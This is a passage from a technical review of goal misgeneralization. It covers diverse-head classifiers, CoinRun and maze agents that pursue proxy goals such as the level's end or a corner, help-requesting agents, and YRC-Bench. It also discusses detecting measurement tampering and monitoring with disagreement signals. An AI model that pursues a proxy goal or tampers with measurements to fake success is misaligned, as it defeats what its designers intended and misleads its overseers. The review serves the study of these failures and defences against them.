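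Cross-entropy should limit the false alarms in practice, because many would occur on pictures that resemble the labelled ones. How well it limits them will depend on the weight $\lambda_1$.

### The number of heads

The designer also has to choose the number of heads without knowing how many goals fit the data. Lee and colleagues compared two heads with four on the collages, where four features predicted the label, and recorded the best head's accuracy on each feature. Using four heads instead of two raised that accuracy from 66.5% to 75.1% on house numbers, but only from 51.5% to 53.4% on photographs, where chance is 50%. Even with as many heads as features, no head did much better than chance on photographs.

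Adding more heads doesn't reliably help. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two, and DivDis did worse with 64. Benoit and colleagues also proved that many diverse classifiers can all be useless. Suppose training leaves the labels of $n$ pictures open. For certain values of $n$, error-correcting codes give a set of $2n-1$ classifiers in which any two agree on at most half the pictures and no classifier labels more than half correctly. With four pictures, that means seven classifiers, none of which gets more than two right. Diversity alone therefore doesn't guarantee that any head has found the intended goal, and the network must already have a bias towards suitable features.

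### The choice of model and pretraining

That bias comes from the network's architecture and its pretraining, meaning what it learned from other data beforehand. Benoit and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC with several combinations. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are two standard image networks, and all the pretraining used ImageNet:

| Network | Pretraining | Ordinary training (%) | DivDis (%) | D-BAT (%) |
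|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 30.1 | 70.5 | 67.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6 | 49.4 | 36.1 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 8.6 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | With labels | 33.1 | 22.7 | 57.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 13.5 | 7.8 | 8.6 |

Switching from the pretrained ResNet to the pretrained ViT lowered the score by 48 points with DivDis but only about 10 with D-BAT. ImageNet accuracy did not predict which network would work best. The best choice also depended on the unlabelled data. In an experiment with D-BAT, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and a ResNet scored 56.7% with one unlabelled set. With the same training data but a different unlabelled set, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the ResNet scored 77.0%.

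The heads of an unpretrained network don't simply disagree at random. Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks on the labels that each classifier assigned and measured how often the new networks agreed on unseen pictures. On Waterbirds, they agreed on 91% of pictures when the labels came from unpretrained DivDis, compared with 55% when the labels were random. The original classifiers had evidently found patterns that networks can learn, but their worst-group accuracy was only 28.9%, compared with 81.3% with pretraining. A flag from such a system would reflect a real difference between two patterns, but perhaps not one that the designer cares about.

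### Disagreement when the goal is clear

A good detector also needs its heads to agree when the goal is clear. Lee and colleagues say that DivDis won't produce diverse heads when only one function can fit the labelled data. They also tested it on MNIST-CIFAR using labelled images with the same mixture as the target set, which made the correct label unambiguous. The head DivDis selected was about as accurate as ordinary training, which is reassuring, but the other head could still have disagreed with it often and raised many false alarms.

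In results from Daniels and colleagues on ordinary Waterbirds, where the labelled pictures include exceptions, the DivDis heads identified the bird in 91.0% of test pictures and the background in 72.9%. A monitor that flags a picture whenever the heads disagree is wrong when exactly one head is wrong, which, given those accuracies, happens on roughly 18% to 36% of pictures. These errors include both false alarms and missed conflicts, and the two accuracies alone aren't enough to work out how many there are of each.

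Better evidence on false alarms comes from a related problem, monitoring a model after deployment. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a disagreement-based monitor designed to stay silent when incoming data change without making the model less accurate. The paper proves that D3M resists such false alarms under certain assumptions, and false alarm rates were also low in its experiments. However, D3M monitors for a loss of accuracy, which presupposes one correct label for each input, so its false alarm rate doesn't carry over directly to goal ambiguity.

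Low disagreement can also mean that training failed to find an existing rival hypothesis. Researchers can't train networks to maximise a count of disagreements directly, so they use smoother substitute losses. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that minimising several of these losses doesn't necessarily maximise disagreement. It proposes a replacement and suggests that methods like D-BAT could benefit from it.

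### Pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

In the measurement-tampering tests, Daniels and colleagues recently applied the same idea to two small pretrained language models, training DivDis on CodeGen-350M and Pythia-1B. DivDis consistently beat the baselines at separating real successes from fake ones, but a method that used more information about the individual measurements did best. The untrusted cases were harder than the trusted ones, which Daniels and colleagues say could make the heads disagree even when the measurements were accurate.

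*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies pretrained image models that adapt to new, unlabelled pictures by making their own predictions more confident. Five runs on blurred pictures differed only in random seed. They ended with nearly the same confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the most confident run was the second least accurate.

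Despite that spread, Shamsi and colleagues report that independently adapted copies tend to follow similar paths. They therefore adapted several copies together and added penalties for similarity. The most effective penalty discouraged the copies from responding to the same changes in the input, much like the 2021 method from Teney, who also co-wrote this paper. Averaging the copies' predictions then improved accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. For detecting ambiguity, the differences between the copies would matter more than the average.

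*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses disagreement as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. It adds several heads to a frozen pretrained network and trains them to agree on clear satellite or aerial images and disagree on blurred ones. This takes little compute, but it would be a poor way to detect ambiguity. In the cow and camel example, heads trained this way would disagree about a blurred cow on grass, where both goals require the same label, and might agree about a sharp picture of a cow on sand, where they require different labels.

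Running many large models on every input takes a lot of compute. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) found that disagreement among pretrained vision models varies systematically with the input, and that a small predictor can partly estimate it from one model's internal representation. This disagreement is about which pictures each model represents as similar. Two models can disagree in this way and still give every picture the same label.

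## Game levels in which the goal always sits in the same place

Researchers have built ambiguous training into simple video games because an agent's movements can reveal more about its goal than a classifier's label does. When a level's coin and its end are in different places, the agent's route usually shows which one it is heading for. Many of these researchers started from Procgen, a set of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

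### What endless levels leave fixed

In procedural generation, an algorithm builds each level from random choices, so an agent can meet a new level every time it plays. The Procgen benchmark randomises features such as layouts, backgrounds and obstacles to stop agents from memorising a series of moves. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels but did badly when the levels came at random, so they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Agents trained on varied levels still needed as many as 10,000 of them to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

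Varying a game's levels only helps an agent learn about the features that vary. In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the far left, and the generator changes the platforms, crates and obstacles but always puts the coin at the far right. After 100,000 levels, an agent has plenty of evidence about how to jump over a saw but none about whether the aim is to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end. As with held-out photographs, testing the agent on new levels from the same generator wouldn't show which aim it had learned.

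### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels. Collecting the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else gave a reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, because the coin may lie on its route. Counting missed coins is therefore not quite enough to show how strongly the agent prefers the end of the level. To get a baseline for an agent that has learned nothing about coins, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would pick up a coin it couldn't see. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicts, even when the coin had been at the far right in every training level. So the coin did influence the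 agents, though usually not enough to change where they went.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. The share of levels that separated the coin from the route to the end was probably a little under 2%, since a randomly placed coin can still lie on that route. With 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000, so the agents had a fair number of chances to learn the difference between getting the coin and reaching the end.

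"The end of the level" turned out to be two different proxies, one in each of the two connected networks that the training algorithm uses. The actor network chooses the moves, and the critic network predicts how much reward is coming. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. In training there was always a wall next to the coin, so the researchers tried levels in which the agent could pass through that wall. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving the agent right, and the agent went through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far.

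At least three goals fit the training levels: get the coin, get to the wall and move right. A designer who considered only the coin and the end of the level would not have thought to build a wall the agent could walk through. Disagreement between the actor and critic could in principle serve as a warning, much like disagreement between the heads of a classifier, but it would come too late because they diverge only at the wall, after the agent has run past the coin.

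### Maze I

In the original Procgen maze game, a mouse looks for cheese that can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When they later put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and enlarged that region from size 1 to size 16. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Improvement was much slower than in CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in a small share of levels had a large effect. One likely reason is that a random coin can be anywhere in the level, whereas cheese in a slightly larger region is still near the corner, so heading there remains a good way to start.

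The agent that Mini and colleagues studied sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, which may be due to where the cheese was placed in training. It lay anywhere in a 5×5 block at the corner, so the agent had to reach the right area and then find the cheese. Mini and colleagues found that the agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. An agent that had learned to head for the corner and turn aside for nearby cheese would behave in roughly this way. If this agent did learn that, it had learned a mixture of the two goals that the test was designed to distinguish.

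Mini and colleagues also found that the agent uses the channels tracking the cheese to choose its route. They replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point of decision in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Changing a single value out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze.

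### Keys and Chests

An agent's learned goal can also diverge from the intended one when the proxy is useful but never directly rewarded. In Keys and Chests, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, so every key is worth collecting. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio. Half the keys were now useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it got distracted by the pictures of its own keys, which the game displays in the top right corner, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them.

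Collecting keys is not perfectly correlated with reward, because an agent that collected keys and never opened a chest would receive none. The agent also often picked up keys without being rewarded. But training didn't penalize a strong preference for keys, since chests were always easy to find.

Shah and colleagues found something similar in a gridworld, a game played on a grid of squares. The agent gets a reward for collecting apples, and monsters attack it. Shields protect the agent but give no reward. The researchers trained an agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. Once it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem, because its training included time without monsters.

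Whether these two cases count as goal ambiguity depends on what one accepts as evidence. The rewards were enough to rule out keys and shields as the source of reward. But the behaviour that earned those rewards was still nearly the best available under either goal, and training strengthens only behaviour. An agent that could reason about its past rewards might rule out the wrong goal, while an agent shaped only by what worked would have no reason to.

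### Maze II and the colour channels

In CoinRun and Maze I, the proxy is a location. In Maze II, Langosco and colleagues placed the objects at random so that position could not guide the agent. In this test, described earlier, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time (n = 102), apparently because it relied more on colour than on shape. That figure excludes runs in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

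Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined this experiment and found that the agent often couldn't see the objects. The game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, each square is then two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

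The shrinking could account for a lot of the apparent preference for the gem, but probably not all of it. If the line and the gem disappear independently, the agent sees only the gem in 40% of levels, both objects in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. An agent with no preference, which goes to whatever it can see and otherwise picks at random, would then reach the gem first in 40 + 20 + 5 = 65% of levels, compared with the actual 89%.

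Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the game to remove these problems. They used 5×5 mazes without dead ends, and redrew the objects in pure colours so both were always visible. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them over more than 10 million episodes. They also set a baseline like the one for the invisible coin. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible one about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of runs counts as a full preference for it.

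The first agent the researchers trained also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They repeated the training 100 times, changing only the random seed, which also determined the training levels. Most of the agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference, although they still moved through the mazes efficiently. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. If the agents were simply seeking yellow, this change shouldn't have mattered.

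The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by looking only at the red grid, only at the green grid or at both. All of these work equally well in training. On a black background, they lead to very different views of the test levels:

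| Choice in the test | Agent that relies on red | Agent that relies on green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Sees both | Sees only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both |
| Red line or green line | Sees only the red line | Sees only the green line |

An agent that relies on green will pick the gem over the red line because its network can't detect the red line. It detects only one of the objects, so its choice doesn't show that it prefers colour to shape. If the line is green instead, the agent can detect both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these are the agents that choose the line. They may well use shape when it is the only cue left.

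If this account is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Across 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second, a fairly strong relationship but weaker than the researchers expected. They also trained 100 agents to reach a pure red line on black, which is visible only in the red grid, and then offered them a yellow line or a red gem. The yellow line looks the same as the training line in the red grid, so under this account the agents should have chosen it. About half chose the gem instead, and the researchers say they can't explain this.

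Varying the random seed also produced some unusual agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Training four agents would give less than a 1% chance of getting one this rare. Langosco and colleagues reported that their results held across several seeds, but so few seeds can show only typical behavior.

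This makes it harder to test whether an agent notices ambiguity. The designer of Maze II saw a choice between colour and shape, but the agent faced a choice between colour channels that no human observer would have thought of. The level with the red line and the yellow gem may not have been ambiguous to the agent at all. If a monitor flagged nothing on that level, one couldn't tell whether it had missed the ambiguity or whether there was no conflict between the features the network could detect. A monitor could also correctly flag a conflict between the red and green grids that the designer would count as a false alarm.

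### Setting the share of distinguishing levels

Langosco and colleagues tested 0% and 2% random coins but nothing in between. Abdel Sadek and colleagues filled in that range with three gridworlds. The first is the corner maze described earlier. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, so the proxy is an object. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. Each gridworld has one generator for ordinary levels and another for levels that nearly always distinguish the two goals. The researchers varied the share of levels from the second generator from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100% for comparison.

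With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. With the dish, 1% was enough, and in CoinRun, 2% was enough. The threshold therefore varies by game, and there is no obvious way to find it for a new game without running the experiment.

They then tried to make better use of the rare levels with minimax-regret training. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is how far it falls short of the best possible score there:

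$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V^R$ is the expected score under the intended reward $R$. Ordinary training tries to raise the average score, whereas minimax-regret training tries to minimize the worst regret. Suppose one level in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner, and finding cheese is worth 1 point. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 points per level on average, which ordinary training may never correct. But an adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret will keep picking that one, and the mouse will lose nearly a full point each time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax solution is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score on any mixture of the levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training.

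Real adversaries are less thorough. The ones tested store levels on which the agent seems to do badly and train it on those more often. This worked for the corner maze when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed. The most advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the stored levels. When given the true best score for every level, it prevented misgeneralization in all three games whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero. When the share was zero, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could create distinguishing levels.

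Normally nobody knows the best possible score, so the adversary estimates it from the agent's highest score on that level. In Keys and Chests, the agent rarely got a high score by luck on levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the agent's poor play looked acceptable. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

The method also needs a correct reward on the distinguishing levels, which is a big assumption because someone must already have specified what the agent should do there. Given that reward, the adversary can find levels where the agent falls short, but it doesn't identify the goal as unclear, and a level can also have high regret just because it is difficult. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in exactly these rare cases, and suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain there.

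### Gridworlds for confused preference learning

Sometimes the reward has to be learned from people's judgments about which of two recorded runs is better. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six gridworlds to study the effect of misleading cues in those recordings. In three of them the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water is a good sign of success, but an agent trained on that cue could stop anywhere. In the other three, position or colour indicates the correct choice in 90% of training levels. For example, the correct door is usually in the upper wall. With the paper's method, IMPEC, a person ranks whichever run should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. In a task with a lava barrier,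 IMPEC scored 17.65 on average over five seeds, against 8.70 for standard training, though the statistical evidence for its advantage across the tasks was fairly weak. IMPEC comes closer to noticing ambiguity than anything in CoinRun, since it uses uncertainty to select the runs to be ranked. But Chen and colleagues scored the final agent's behaviour, so the results don't show whether that uncertainty was about the misleading cue.

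### Predicting which goal wins

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that which object an agent pursues is somewhat predictable, even if it depends on colour channels and random seeds. The study trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Some agents trained on a single goal, and others on one goal and then a second. Every agent then chose between two objects, in 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairs that can be made from four colours and six shapes.

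For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores gives the chance that the agent reaches one object before the other. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the object pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent reached first more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This result shows that an agent's choices are consistent with one another, but not that they can be predicted from its training.

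For that harder task, Brown and Young built a model that takes only the training history as input and uses the same 57 parameters for all the agents. It picked the right object 87.71% of the time on the data they fitted it to. When they left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figure was 79.03%.

Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, contrary to the usual reading of Maze II. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. There were exceptions. For example, an agent trained on a red cross mainly went for crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly went for red objects. Brown and Young attribute the general pattern to the type of image network they used, which earlier research had found to favour shape. Their red, green and blue objects also each appear in a single colour grid,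 so they don't overlap as yellow does with red and green. Saying that agents prefer colour, or that they prefer shape, is too broad to be useful without knowing the network and how the objects were drawn.

Earlier training also affected which features an agent valued. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still liked blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, as with a red diamond followed by a red cross, the agent came to value red even more and learned much less about crosses, presumably because red already led it to the reward. Two agents with the same final training data can therefore resolve the same ambiguity differently because of their earlier training. However, Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history, so some of these differences may come from the random seed, which alone produced large differences among the 1,000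 maze agents.

CoinRun, the mazes and the two-object tests measure which goal the agent pursues, not whether it notices that training left the choice open. Brown and Young also recorded when the agent reached neither object within 200 steps. But agents also failed to pursue objects that had little in common with their training goal, and some may have got stuck, so this outcome doesn't necessarily mean that the agent declined to choose. These agents never had to choose between, say, a green ring and a blue cross during training, yet most of their choices fitted a consistent ranking. To find out whether anything in the agent registers the ambiguity, an experiment has to give it another way to respond, such as the option of asking an expert for help that Trinh and colleagues added to CoinRun.

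## Agents that ask for help or propose rival rewards

Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent hand its next move to an expert at any step, an option that ordinary game tests lack. A year earlier, Armstrong and colleagues had used an agent that inferred two possible rewards and let a person choose between them. Both groups trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and tested on levels with the coin in a random place.

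### A weak agent and an expert

Trinh and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a "weak agent" on ordinary levels only and an expert on the altered levels, where coins were placed randomly. The expert stood in for a human supervisor who knows what to do in the altered levels. The researchers then ran the weak agent on altered levels, using 1,000 random seeds for each experiment. Whenever a warning signal crossed a threshold, the expert chose one move and then control returned to the weak agent. A run scored 10 if the agent reached the coin and 0 if it didn't.

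Requests take up a supervisor's time, but this burden varies so much between applications that the researchers left it out of the reward. They instead recorded the ask-for-help percentage, which is the share of time steps on which the agent asks. Each method's average score is plotted as a curve against this percentage. A method with a higher curve at a given percentage gets more from the same number of requests.

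Five of the signals come from the network's choice of move. At each step, the network gives every possible move a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The agent asks for help if the highest probability, the highest logit, or the probability or logit of the move it picked is low. The fifth signal is entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many moves. None of these signals requires further training of the agent.

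The researchers set the thresholds by running the weak agent on ordinary levels and recording each signal at every step. For example, if the threshold is the 20th percentile of the highest probability, the agent asks for help whenever its most probable move has a lower probability than on 80% of those steps.

All five signals raised the score above what the weak agent achieved alone, even when requests were rare, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But the agent mostly asked for help when it reached the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may detect only at the wall that the level hasn't ended as usual. The expert can still turn the agent around at that point in CoinRun, but the request would come too late in a task where the mistake is irreversible.

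### The request rate on altered levels

A threshold at the $p$th percentile triggers a request on $p$% of steps in ordinary levels, by construction. The researchers plotted the request rate on altered levels against the percentile and found that it was very close to $p$% there as well. They mention this only in passing, but it matters a great deal for detection. Treat each request as an alarm that the level has changed. Then, at every threshold,

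$$\Pr(\text{ask} \mid \text{ordinary level}) = p\% \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(\text{ask} \mid \text{altered level}) \approx p\%$$

The left-hand side is the false alarm rate and the right-hand side is the hit rate. When the two are equal at every threshold, the alarm does no better than chance. A supervisor who only counted requests could not tell that the coins had moved.

A flat rate doesn't by itself prove that the requests are badly timed, because most steps on an altered level involve no conflict between the goals. An agent jumping over a saw should jump whichever goal it has. If the coin matters on only 5 steps out of 100, a signal that fired on all 5, and at the usual 20% elsewhere, would raise the overall rate only from 20% to 24%. But the researchers inspected individual runs and found few requests at the coin, which rules out good timing here. And if the overall rate stays the same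 while requests become more frequent at the wall, the agent must be asking for help less often in the rest of the level than it did in training.

The expert's moves also change where the agent goes, so the rate depends on both the expert and the weak agent. It would be cleaner to record the signal on altered levels without letting the expert intervene, and to report it separately for steps near the coin, steps at the wall and all other steps.

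### Anomaly detection and random requests

Trinh and colleagues next tried to detect the misplaced coin directly. They used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns to map its training examples into the smallest possible sphere and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. They trained it on observations from the weak agent's runs in ordinary levels. One version received the raw screen, and the other the activations in the next-to-last layer of the agent's network. A coin in the middle of a level never occurs in training, so the researchers hoped the score would rise as soon as one appeared.

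The version that used the agent's activations clearly beat the five action signals. The raw-screen version barely beat them, possibly because the coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters.

An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than the action signals and about as well as Deep SVDD. This is probably because random requests start early. If the moves that decide whether the agent gets the coin take 10 steps, an agent that asks 10% of the time has a 65% chance of getting expert help on at least one of them ($1 - 0.9^{10}$), while an agent that waits until it reaches the wall gets no help with those moves.

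Deep SVDD on the agent's activations also triggered requests for help throughout the level, and the researchers found no correlation between those requests and the coin's appearance. Its advantage over the action signals may therefore come entirely from triggering requests earlier.

Trinh and colleagues studied whether asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, has summarized their answer as "mostly yes", with substantial weaknesses in the current methods. That is a fair summary of the effect of getting help. But random requests bring the same benefit without using any information about the level, so a higher score isn't evidence that an agent noticed anything. Any test of this kind needs a baseline that asks for help at random, at the same rate as the agent.

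### Policies trained on the altered levels

To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two upper-bound policies on the altered levels themselves. At each step, such a policy chooses between the weak agent's move and the expert's. One policy saw the screen, and the other saw only the weak agent's next-to-last layer. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone on the kind of levels it had trained on. Their request rates, however, were very different:

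| What the policy saw | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that saw the screen consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy that saw only internal features tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. Many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so asking there worked well even without locating the coin.

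These policies learned from rewards on the altered levels, so they can't be used in practice and they aren't ambiguity detectors. By the end of training, the rewards had settled which goal was right, and the screen policy had learned to hand over control when the coin is visible. The 11.4% and 0% show that the screen contains a usable cue, but not whether the policy would also ask for help when the coin is at the right-hand end. Asking there would be a false alarm about the goal, since the weak agent needs no help.

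### Does the weak agent represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. They argue that PPO doesn't capture things that aren't immediately relevant to reward, which would limit any method of asking for help that relies on the trained agent's internals. This is plausible because an agent can reach the coin on ordinary levels by running right, so training does little to make it distinguish the coin from the scenery. The lack of a coin representation would explain why requests based on the agent's activations had nothing to do with the coin.

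The evidence is indirect, though, because PPO trained the second policy to score well, not to identify coins. Ledges were an easy cue that worked, so the policy may have relied on them and ignored a fainter trace of the coin in the same features. The policy did ask about half as often when the coin was present, but that could reflect where coins and ledges occur in the levels, so it isn't good evidence that the features represent the coin.

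The policy also had access to only one layer, close to the output, where much of the information not needed to choose a move may already be gone. Mini and colleagues found channels that track the cheese inside a maze agent that often ignores it. Learning about the target was more useful for that agent, because the cheese moved around within a small region during training, whereas the coin always stood beside the wall. So the maze result isn't enough to refute the claim about CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues' invisible-coin baseline is more direct evidence, because it showed that a visible coin influenced their CoinRun agents, although the agent that Trinh and colleagues trained could be different.

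A simple check, which the researchers did not report, would be to freeze the weak agent and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from each layer whether a coin is on the screen. If the probe succeeded at any layer, the agent would contain the information and the asking methods would have failed to use it. If it failed at every layer, the researchers' conclusion would be much stronger.

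### YRC-Bench

CoinRun is a single game, so the same four researchers then tested whether agents time their requests for help better in other environments. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench, which has 19 environments; YRC stands for "yield and request control". The journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls the setting YRC-0 because the agent does not interact with the expert during training. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether the novice or the expert acts. The policy can use the screen and the novice's internals, but it has no information about how the expert works.

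Unlike the CoinRun study, the benchmark charges for help. If $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the game's reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the cost-adjusted reward is

$$r_t(\alpha) = R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar{R}\, x_t$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the expert acts and 0 if the novice does. $\bar{R}$ is the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks, and the user sets the price $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert averages 10 points over 100 steps, so $\bar{R}$ is 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, each request costs 0.05 points. A policy that earns 10 points with 20 requests keeps 9, while one that leaves all 100 steps to the expert keeps 5. At $\alpha = 1$, leaving everything to the expert earns about nothing.

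Since users will differ in how heavily they penalize requests for help, the benchmark measures performance at six values of the penalty $\alpha$ and reports the area under the curve of average return against $\alpha$. It estimates the error by resampling 256 of 1,600 episodes 1,000 times at each value of $\alpha$. This score is better than the number of coins reached because unnecessary requests lower it. But the penalty for a request is the same whether the novice was unsure of a jump or had the wrong goal.

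Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods, including five signals based on logits, Deep SVDD with various inputs, and simple rules such as always asking. No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability tuned in advance, again beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. The signals based on logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, but Deep SVDD did better in the CoinRun study, so how detectors rank in one game is evidently a poor guide to how they rank in another.

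The researchers also trained upper-bound policies on the test tasks, as in the CoinRun study. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies given the screen did better than policies given only the novice's internals. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't acquire useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty. The evidence supports this claim better than the stronger claim that the network doesn't represent the coin.

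The way the benchmark tunes its thresholds for asking for help is a problem for studying goals. No expert is available during training, so the benchmark simulates the test on training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the real novice as the expert. This worked well overall, and using the true test conditions instead brought little improvement in most environments. But although the undertrained agent is less skilled than the novice, the simulation does not give them different goals. If both had trained on levels with the coin at the end, both could be running for the wall rather than the coin. The thresholds would then be tuned to call for help when the agent lacks skill rather than when it has a mistaken goal.

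### Which of its shifts concern goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a "proxy-distinguishing" shift as one from training levels that mostly don't distinguish the proxy from the intended goal to new levels that mostly do. None of the shifts that Danesh and colleagues list for YRC-Bench was built to meet this definition:

| Environments | What changes in the test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
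| MiniGrid (3) | Larger grids, longer routes and wider lava gaps | Planning and navigation |
| Procgen (11) | Hard levels replace easy ones | Skill at the game |
| CLIPort (5) | New object shapes and colours | Unfamiliar objects |

CoinRun is one of the 11 Procgen games, and here the agent trains on easy levels and then faces hard ones. The coin is at the right-hand end in both, so the same route still leads to the coin and the end of the level. The maze game also gets harder, but its training levels don't restrict the cheese to one corner. In the CLIPort tasks, a robot arm follows written instructions that specify the goal. A colour might still have accompanied a shape throughout training by accident, but Danesh and colleagues didn't build in or measure such an ambiguity.

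The MiniGrid task DistShift comes closest to testing which goal an agent has learned. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses it as a case study because the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The paper reports on an agent whose policy is a human-readable decision tree. The tree already showed that the agent hadn't learned the general goal, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava was moved. Getting stuck is a capability failure. It would be a clear case of goal misgeneralization if the agent found its way around the moved lava but went to the corner where the goal used to be. The change YRC-Bench lists for DistShift is a larger grid with longer routes, and the listing doesn't mention moving the goal out of its corner.

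The benchmark's successes fit this reading. Simple signals came close to the upper bound in three environments. In one, the agent must cross a gap in lava, and in another, it must find a key, unlock a door and walk to the goal. In the third, a climbing game, the signals distinguished obstacles like those in training from new kinds of gap. In all three, a novice with the right goal might make a bad move. An agent that runs past a coin is a different problem, because it may be as sure of its next move as it was in training.

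### Two candidate rewards

A low-confidence signal can't reveal a second goal that the agent has never considered, so Armstrong and colleagues had their agent construct one. Their method, ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"), resembles DivDis, except that its hypotheses are rewards instead of classifiers.

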